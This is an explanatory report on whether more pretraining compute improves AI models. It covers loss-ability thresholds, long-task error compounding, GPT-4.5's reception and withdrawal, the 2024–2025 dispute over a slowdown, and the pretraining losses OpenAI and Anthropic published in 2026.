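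The link between loss and ability is well suited to the $100 billion question because pure scaling also keeps the data and design fixed. But the largest of these models was trained with only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. Scores also rose gradually as loss fell below the threshold, so a model that reached it had only begun to gain the ability. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not reach any new thresholds.

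Even without a threshold, a test score is harder to predict than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the wrong answer options, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Only 40% had a correlation that high when the measure compared the correct answer with the wrong options.

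Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a wrong one from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, researchers would also have to predict which wrong options become more probable as models grow.

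### Long tasks multiply small improvements

The multiplication that makes five-digit sums difficult also applies to work with many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used it to argue that small gains in accuracy can be worth far more than they seem. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the longest task it completes with probability s has

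H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed, since their errors would pile up. Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula rewards improvement.

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
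| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it turns a 100-step task from one that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Scores on a benchmark of short questions could therefore level off while models became able to do much longer tasks.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what $100 billion might achieve. Suppose that errors per step fell by 62 to 69%, the same proportion as the reducible loss in the rented run. A model with 99% success per step would then reach about 99.6 or 99.7%. Its chance of completing a 100-step task would rise from 37% to around 70%, and the longest task it could complete at least half the time would grow from about 69 steps to about 200.

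That would be a useful gain, but reaching 90% on the 100-step task would require cutting errors tenfold. Under the Chinchilla formulas, that would take about six tenfold increases in compute, and the rented run provides fewer than three, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP. This estimate assumes that errors on useful tasks fall in proportion to reducible loss, which nobody has shown. If they fall faster, the case for scaling is stronger.

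Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of model size with a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number beside each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan, so the test mostly measured whether it could keep carrying out the same instruction.

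They compared open models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The improvement did not appear to shrink as the models grew, although each family had at most four sizes, which is too few to establish a scaling law. Taking a majority vote over several attempts did not produce the same gain.

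The results also contradict the assumption of a fixed error rate, because accuracy fell as the task went on. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. If it had kept even 99% accuracy at every step, it would have lasted about 69 turns. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. Models did somewhat worse after a long history with no errors, and considerably worse after a history that contained mistakes. One plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same vein, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

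Size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns if the history was correct, but they made more errors if it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. Another test gave the model all the words at once. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. The change from V3 to R1 came from post-training, so long tasks can become possible without a larger pretraining run.

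Assuming that steps are independent can also make the forecast too pessimistic for real work. Suppose that a model never fails on half of its tasks and has 98% success per step on the other half. Its average is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% predicted from the average, because its errors are concentrated in the harder tasks. Models can also notice and fix mistakes. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors does as well as one with 99.9% success per step. Such corrections don't count in the running-total test, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

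### The best scores that a compute budget can reach

Experiments with a few models can't show how much compute matters once developers have done their best with post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a large collection of finished models. It combines about 5,000 results from existing leaderboards with tests of another 2,400 open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and estimates the pretraining compute behind each model.

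For each of six benchmarks, researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute. The curve estimates the score a developer could reach with good post-training. To test whether the curve held over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reachable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
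|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Mostly, after some early drift |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, later models exceeded it |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42% | Yes |

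On four of the six tests, the share of later models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Two years of better post-training did not greatly change what a given amount of pretraining could achieve on these four. In mathematics, however, the limit kept rising.

The contrast is clearest at 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in the collection, the expected score of the best models of this size rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Larger models kept their advantage in knowledge. Part of the rise in mathematics may still reflect more training compute, since a recent small model can train on far more text than an older one of the same size.

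On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the best post-trained models with the same compute, but in mathematics they score far below them. Pure scaling would therefore probably help most on tasks that require broad knowledge. Its effect on mathematics is harder to predict because it depends heavily on how much post-training can improve the larger model.

Zhang and colleagues did not run a controlled experiment. Developers with more compute often have better data and more skilled staff, so some of the improvement along the curves may come from those advantages rather than from compute. Knowing a model's compute reduced the error in predicting the next period's limit by only about a fifth, compared with using a single limit for all models. Zhang and colleagues also tested the curves only within the range of compute that earlier models had used, so the curves provide little evidence about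 a run of 10²⁸ FLOP.

### Two old forecasts

Two older forecasts offer a further check because they extrapolated benchmark scores to budgets that nobody had yet spent. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a forum writer called Lanrian used the scores of the eight GPT-3 models to predict those of larger models. Lanrian grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled each to run from chance to the best possible score, and fitted S-shaped curves of score against loss. Lanrian then used the 2020 scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss.

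The forecast was that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more compute and would more likely than not arrive with 100,000 to 1 million times more. At 2020 prices, that larger increase would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Spending $100 billion would have bought about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, an amount between those of the bought and rented runs considered here. Lanrian expected better software and cheaper chips to reduce the cost to perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion.

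Google's PaLM provided the first test in 2022. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Lanrian found that its average score was right on the trend, but results varied by category. PaLM did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks, and worse on answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what pronouns refer to. The match is less impressive than it looks, because PaLM also had two years of improvements in training methods, and without them it might have fallen below the trend. Lanrian also had to infer PaLM's loss from its size and data.

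OpenAI published GPT-4's results on only four of the benchmarks. Its average was again close to the trend, though it scored better than predicted on school science and worse on pronouns and on reading with arithmetic. By then the tests were nearly solved, so they were of little use for judging further scaling. The forecast predicted average scores well up to roughly 65 times GPT-3's compute, but nobody has tested its predictions for $100 billion of scaling. It also had no category for mathematics word problems, where PaLM made its most striking advance.

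The other forecast was a much worse guide to what AI systems would achieve. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended a curve that OpenAI had published for GPT-4, showing how often models of different sizes wrote working solutions to 23 programming problems. Assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, Lohn estimated a success rate of 64% for a $10 million model and 74% for a $100 million one. Extending the curve gave about 80% for $1 billion and just over 91% for $1 trillion, which implies roughly 88% for $100 billion.

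When Lohn wrote this, GPT-4 itself, adapted for programming, had already solved a record 94.4% of the full set of problems. Lohn calculated that reaching the same rate by scale alone would cost over a quadrillion dollars. In June 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92% of the full set at the first attempt. According to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

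Lohn's curve describes what happens when only scale changes, so these results don't refute it. They also cover the whole benchmark, on which GPT-4 had scored 67%, and not just the 23 problems. But anyone who had used the curve to predict when AI would solve such problems would have misjudged the cost by several orders of magnitude. Lohn wrote at the time that inventive use of existing models was bringing larger gains than scale.

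### Average scores and particular abilities

The forecast from GPT-3 was accurate for the average score but not for the individual categories. This is to be expected, because forecasting errors on separate tests partly cancel out when many are averaged. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they reduced their six benchmarks to three underlying factors, which explained about 95% of the differences between models. Only one factor rose steadily with compute. A developer can therefore use loss to predict roughly how much better a larger model will be overall, at least over one or two tenfold increases in scale, but not which abilities will improve.

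The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how hard the second part is. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suggested that this might be because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later did better than chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Brown and colleagues had trained GPT-3 and studied it at eight sizes, but still could not tell that more scale would be enough.

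PaLM still could not do dozens of other BIG-Bench tasks, and its loss did not show which of them a larger model would manage first. People can match abilities to losses once a model exists, as Pachocki has done for some of OpenAI's models, but they can't predict from this which abilities will appear when loss next falls. The evidence gives reason to expect that the $100 billion run would produce a model with higher average scores and wider knowledge that can complete longer tasks. It neither establishes nor rules out two new abilities as broad as few-shot learning.

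Lohn proposes breaking important tasks into simpler parts that improve predictably, so that developers can estimate when models will be able to do the whole task. This should help with tasks like long addition, where the parts are obvious. It is much less useful for abilities that nobody has thought to test, which was nearly the case for few-shot learning before GPT-2 and GPT-3.

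## The large training runs of 2023 to 2025 and the dispute over a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for nearly two years no company sold a model that had clearly taken much more compute to train, though several were working on one. In November 2024, three news organizations reported within a week that these larger models had disappointed the people building them, and a public argument began over whether scaling was still worthwhile.

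### The reports about Orion

The Information published the first report, about a model OpenAI called Orion internally. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes the report's main findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May 2024 that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model. Employees who tried it found that it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language tasks and perhaps no better at programming.

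Bloomberg's sources then said, in a story NDTV also carried, that Orion had done poorly on unfamiliar programming questions. Two of them blamed this partly on a shortage of code to train on. At Google, a forthcoming version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost should have produced. In a Reuters article, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) reported similar delays. Sutskever told them that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

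Most of these details came from anonymous insiders, and OpenAI was still working on Orion's post-training. Orion was also judged against the large improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI had nearly three years between them to improve its data and methods. Orion probably took closer to ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Under the Chinchilla formulas, a 65-fold increase in compute removes about half of the reducible loss, while a tenfold increase removes about a third. Orion could therefore have matched the scaling law exactly and still disappointed its developers.

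### GPT-4.5 and its scores

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune that OpenAI had originally intended it to be GPT-5 (Nusca, 2025, *What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot*).

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimates, with large error bars, that it was about ten times GPT-4's, from five times the parameters and twice the data. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, gave the same figure in notes quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. A higher estimate of 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumes three months of training on 100,000 H100s and would make the increase 15- to 30-fold.

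OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
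| MMMLU | Exam questions in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It gained 24 points on factual questions and 27 in mathematics, but only 7 on fixing software. The large gain on factual questions is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that scores on broad knowledge depend heavily on pretraining compute. The much smaller o3-mini answered far fewer factual questions correctly than GPT-4.5 but scored far higher in mathematics and on fixing software because of its post-training.

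A model can lower its loss by learning additional obscure facts, without getting much better at reasoning. This would be likely if a developer had plenty of ordinary web pages left to add but little difficult mathematics or code. GPT-4.5's scores partly fit that explanation, although its gains in science and mathematics suggest it learned more than facts.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the idea that GPT-4.5 had fallen short. In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, he said that OpenAI uses its earlier models to project what an order of magnitude more compute, plus efficiency gains, should bring, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection. He also named a new ability, drawing pictures with text characters, which is much narrower than few-shot learning. Outsiders could not check his claim directly because OpenAI's announcement did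 not include the projection.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared GPT-4.5's benchmark scores with a trend fitted to eight text-only Llama 3 models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta had released these models within eight months, so their training methods probably differed little. The trend related scores to pretraining compute, and tmychow extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in returns, but weaker evidence about the effect of compute alone, because OpenAI's data and post-training differed from Meta's and could have raised the scores.

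GPT-4.5 also combined scaling with other changes. In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the model to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations", but in an appendix it credited the better scores to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning". It also used new post-training methods that relied on data from smaller models.

Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reports that Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team had to train the model across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a podcast with the team, describes changes during the run that helped more than expected, and a bug in PyTorch, a widely used software library, that caused several seemingly unrelated errors until an engineer found it. There is no sign that the bug damaged the finished model, and Chen said that OpenAI had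 also stopped and restarted runs for earlier models. But a run that changes partway through is hard to compare with the small, uniform runs used to derive the scaling laws.

### Price, reception and withdrawal

Altman called GPT-4.5 "a giant, expensive model" (Axios, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*, 2025) and warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" (Axios, *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet*, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Fortune (2025) calculated that this was 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

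Most people noticed only a modest difference. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57 to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query. Karpathy found everything a little better, but "not exactly in ways that are trivial to point to". In his informal public poll on five pairs of answers, most voters preferred the older model's answer in four. He recalled that people at a hackathon two years earlier had struggled to find clear examples of GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5. If that experience was typical, a tenfold increase in compute may always have been hard to notice in ordinary conversation.

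GPT-4.5's improvement also looked smaller because it was compared with GPT-4o, which came out 14 months after the original GPT-4 and had better data and post-training. tmychow estimates that leading models of mid-2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed at least as well. Customers therefore already had much of the improvement over GPT-4 when GPT-4.5 arrived.

On April 14, 2025, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, the service developers use to build products on its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists July 14 as the shutdown date and GPT-4.1 as the replacement. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in an article reprinted by Ammon News, that GPT-4.1 matched or beat GPT-4.5 in key areas at a much lower cost. One developer disagreed, writing in a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in their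 own tests but was "far from 4.5-preview".

Paying users could still choose GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company removed the model's replacement, GPT-4.1, from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled GPT-4.5's retirement for June, citing limited usage.

The withdrawal of GPT-4.5 is better evidence about its value for money than about its ability. It cost over 37 times as much as GPT-4.1 per input token, so it could have been clearly better and still not worth the price for most uses. A $100 billion model could have the same problem, since it would cost far more to serve than current models.

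### Grok, Llama 4 Behemoth and Gemini 3

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in the same month as GPT-4.5 and said it had trained the model with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Interconnects guessed that GPT-4.5 was still much bigger.

Estimates of the training compute for Grok 4, which followed in July 2025, differ by about a factor of ten. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people put it at 10²⁷ FLOP and others closer to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training the model cost about $500 million, which would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per chip-hour. xAI attributed much of the model's improvement to reinforcement learning on a scale comparable to pretraining, so the total includes more than pretraining compute.

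Transformer writes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Lohn, who made the 2023 forecast about programming scores, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". The comparison suggests that a better recipe can make up for a large difference in compute, but it doesn't show that compute did little for Grok 4. Testing that would require a smaller Grok trained with the same recipe, and xAI has not published such a comparison.

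Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, or above roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and says it did not clearly outperform the best competing models. Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, before it had finished training, and presented it as a teacher for smaller models, whose scores reflect some of the benefit of such a run. Behemoth therefore provides little evidence that scaling has hit a limit and no evidence of a jump in capability.

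Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, had a much warmer reception. The investor Tunguz (2025) reported in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage* that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 19 of 20 benchmarks. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed the gains to better pretraining and post-training. He said that the step from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any Google had seen and that he saw no sign of a limit.

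Tunguz concluded that the scaling laws were intact. But he also wrote, without giving a source, that Gemini 3 had about a trillion parameters, the same number as Gemini 2.5. If the two models were the same size, the gain came from better methods, better data or longer training, and only longer training would be pure scaling. Vinyals' explanation shows that pretraining could still improve, but not that larger runs caused the improvement.

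Nesov guesses that Google pretrained Gemini 3 Pro with 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, or about 1.6 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the common estimate for GPT-4.5. If both estimates are roughly right, two models with similar pretraining compute had very different results nine months apart. GPT-4.5's reception is then a poor guide to what that much compute can achieve with a better recipe, and it is hard to infer from Gemini 3's success how much more compute would help by itself.

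### The case that returns were shrinking

Sutskever's doubts mattered because he had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. In 2024 he told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". By late 2025 he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he was calling for a return to research. One of his reasons was that models generalize much less well than people do, so better scores may not bring the flexible learning that would make models far more useful. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that his company had much less money than its rivals and stood to gain if people believed him, which is a reason for caution but doesn't refute his argument.

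OpenAI's team partly agreed with him. According to Deciphr AI's summary, they said that data had replaced compute as the limit on the best models they could produce. One said the transformer was spectacular at using data but had "a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain". The team still expected the scaling laws to continue for a long time. These views are compatible if further reductions in loss come mostly from text that teaches a model little about difficult problems.

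The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been making a broader criticism for years. The Obsolete Newsletter credits him with the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall", from March 2022, and says he argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. His first warning was a poor guide to the next year, when PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but the second fits the Orion reports much better.

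GPT-4.5's results also support the critics' concern about reliability. On SimpleQA, the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly and 37.1% incorrectly, so it almost never declined to answer. The share of wrong answers had fallen from GPT-4o's 61.8%, but only because GPT-4.5 could answer more questions correctly. It had not become better at declining questions it would get wrong.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who formerly led Cohere's research lab, also argued that returns to scale were shrinking. She held that compute had become a less reliable predictor of performance, since small recent models could beat much larger old ones. This is a strong argument against judging a model by its size, but it doesn't settle what happens when a developer trains a much larger model with a recent recipe, because the recipe that improved the small model might also improve the large one.

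Another version of the argument is that scaling works but costs too much. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown asking whether companies would really train models that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down," he said. Many people at the time thought post-training was a better investment. Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, saw "saturated performance" in pretraining but plenty of room for improvement in post-training, according to Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall*.

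### The case that scaling had only paused

Altman publicly denied that there was any wall. In a podcast that Bloomberg quoted, Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe, and said he would bet on their continuing but was not certain. He thought a shortage of data could derail progress but expected companies to get around it. He had also predicted that the cost of training a leading model would rise from $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion within a few years. Both men ran companies whose fundraising depended on continued progress, so their spending may be more informative than their statements.

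OpenAI's next flagship model seemed to be evidence against Altman's claim. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased compute about a hundredfold with each full generation. According to Epoch AI, reasoning methods had made post-training a cheaper way to improve models, and OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, lacked the time and compute for the experiments needed to apply those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. On this account, OpenAI's choice of a better investment for 2025 doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working.

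Nesov's argument is about hardware. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has grown about twelvefold every two years.

| Year | Training system | Peak speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ |
| 2026 | 400,000 newer Nvidia chips in Abilene, Texas | 10²¹ |
| 2028 to 2030 (forecast) | 5 gigawatts of later chips | 1.2 to 2.5 × 10²² |

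New models appear well after the clusters that train them, since a company has to install the chips, run the pretraining for months and then do the post-training. Nesov thinks the public saw almost no pretraining scaling in 2023 and 2024 because models released then mostly used older systems or put extra compute into cutting costs. He counts Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as the first models to combine a larger pretraining run with up-to-date reinforcement learning.

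GPT-4.5 did use a 2024 system, but some of the models people compared it with may already have used four or five times GPT-4's compute, so Nesov thinks its real advantage over them was only about threefold. The 5-gigawatt systems would provide 120 to 250 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 had, and Nesov argues that people can infer very little about an increase that large from a threefold one. At 40% of peak speed, three months on a 5-gigawatt system would yield 4 to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about the same as the rented $100 billion run. Nesov later gave a more modest forecast of about 900 times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for models of 2028 to 2030.

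Josh You of Epoch AI gave Transformer a similar explanation. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit around half of its chips for about three months, while also needing chips to serve customers and run experiments.

A chip shortage explains why companies did not train even larger models, but not why OpenAI did so little with GPT-4.5. If it was a much better base model, the obvious next step was to turn it into a reasoning model, but OpenAI never released one. Nesov again attributes this to hardware. Reasoning models produce long answers, and GPT-4.5 may have had about 7 trillion parameters, too many for the 1.5 terabytes of memory in a standard eight-chip server. Racks with 13.7 terabytes were only beginning to arrive in early 2025. This explanation is plausible,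 but the parameter count is a guess. The explanation also partly supports the critics, because a model that people cannot use properly until new hardware arrives is a less attractive investment.

### What each view predicted for 2026

The two sides disagreed more about why models would improve in 2026 than about whether they would. Sutskever expected existing methods to bring further improvements, but thought a transformation would need new ideas. If Marcus and Hooker were right, each increase in scale would bring smaller gains than the one before, and companies that spent the most on training would gain little advantage over those with better methods. Amodei's bet implied that larger pretraining runs would keep producing clearly better models. Altman had told Reddit users in 2024 that agents would be the next thing to feel like a giant breakthrough, and these would depend on post-training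 as well as scale.

Forecasters also disagreed about how soon larger runs would return. Epoch AI expected the easy improvements from post-training to run out, because post-training compute could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. tmychow also expected a return to pretraining, because a larger model might need less reasoning to reach the same answer and so cost less to use. The forecaster You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

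Nesov predicted steady growth with no sudden return. The 2026 system in his table could supply about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, though models from such a run might not reach customers until 2027. He expected growth to slow after about 2030 unless an AI company was earning around a trillion dollars a year. In February 2026, the international panel led by Bengio declined to choose between these views. It thought progress before 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

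## What the pretraining losses published in 2026 show

Through 2025, the leading laboratories kept their losses secret, so outsiders argued about pretraining from anonymous reports, product launches and guesses about chips. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5, and on December 4 Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Both were writing about safety. Pachocki had proposed that developers commit not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better, and Kaplan thinks loss is good for forecasting but flawed as a limit. Their figures also show whether the laboratories' base models were still getting better at prediction.

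### OpenAI's thirteen base models

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Models are less likely to have memorized this code than code on the public web. The scores are for base models, so they leave out whatever post-training added. Letting a model reason in writing doesn't lower its loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a news summary of Pachocki's post.

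| Model | Release | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

Pachocki connects a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. Solving open problems is a new kind of task for a language model, so this counts as a capability jump. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, where perplexity is almost exactly 2 and the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. He doesn't specify which capabilities, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

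The loss fell by 0.114 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, while GPT-6.2 Astra could do original mathematics, so equal drops in loss can come with very different changes in ability. This helps the case for a $100 billion run, which the scaling formulas predict would lower loss only slightly. But OpenAI also changed its post-training a great deal after GPT-4.5, so the lower loss may explain only part of the improvement.

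### How sharp the break in 2026 was

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham analyzed his figures for METR. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines, which met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI would get from its internal model's 0.732 to Pachocki's window in about 2.5 to 4 months at the later rate, or 1.5 to 2.5 years at the earlier rate.

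The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The fit has to estimate two slopes, a starting level and the date of the break from about a dozen points, and the second line covers only nine months. METR left out the unreleased model, which was the cautious choice because its loss was lower than any released model's and including it would probably have made the second line steeper.

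The points are also less independent than they look. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, which suggests that OpenAI built all three on the same pretraining run or very similar ones. They may represent only one attempt at pretraining, but their release dates span almost a year, so the first line is flat partly because of what OpenAI chose to release.

GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base than GPT-4, but the later GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level. According to Mowshowitz, even GPT-5.5 scored only about the same as GPT-4.5.

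Comparing only the best base models gives a much gentler acceleration. Loss fell by 0.114 in the 27 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, and by 0.115 in the almost 21 months from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about a third faster. These three points hide that nearly all of the second drop came in 2026, so METR's break is real in the sense that OpenAI's released models improved suddenly. But the improvement was sudden partly because OpenAI had gone a year without releasing anything better than GPT-4.5.

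Release dates can distort the slope too. Suppose a company finishes two pretraining runs a year apart, and releases the first model nine months after its run ends and the second three months after. The releases are six months apart, so the loss seems to fall twice as fast as it did between the runs. A company that speeds up its post-training and safety testing would produce a steeper curve for a while without any change in pretraining.

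### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses start with its first Claude model and end with three that it had not released. 机器之心 lists these values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
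| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| First internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Second internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Third internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The strongest model that Anthropic uses internally has the lowest pretraining loss. It scored 186.3 on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4. In August, before it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic already had a model with nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2.

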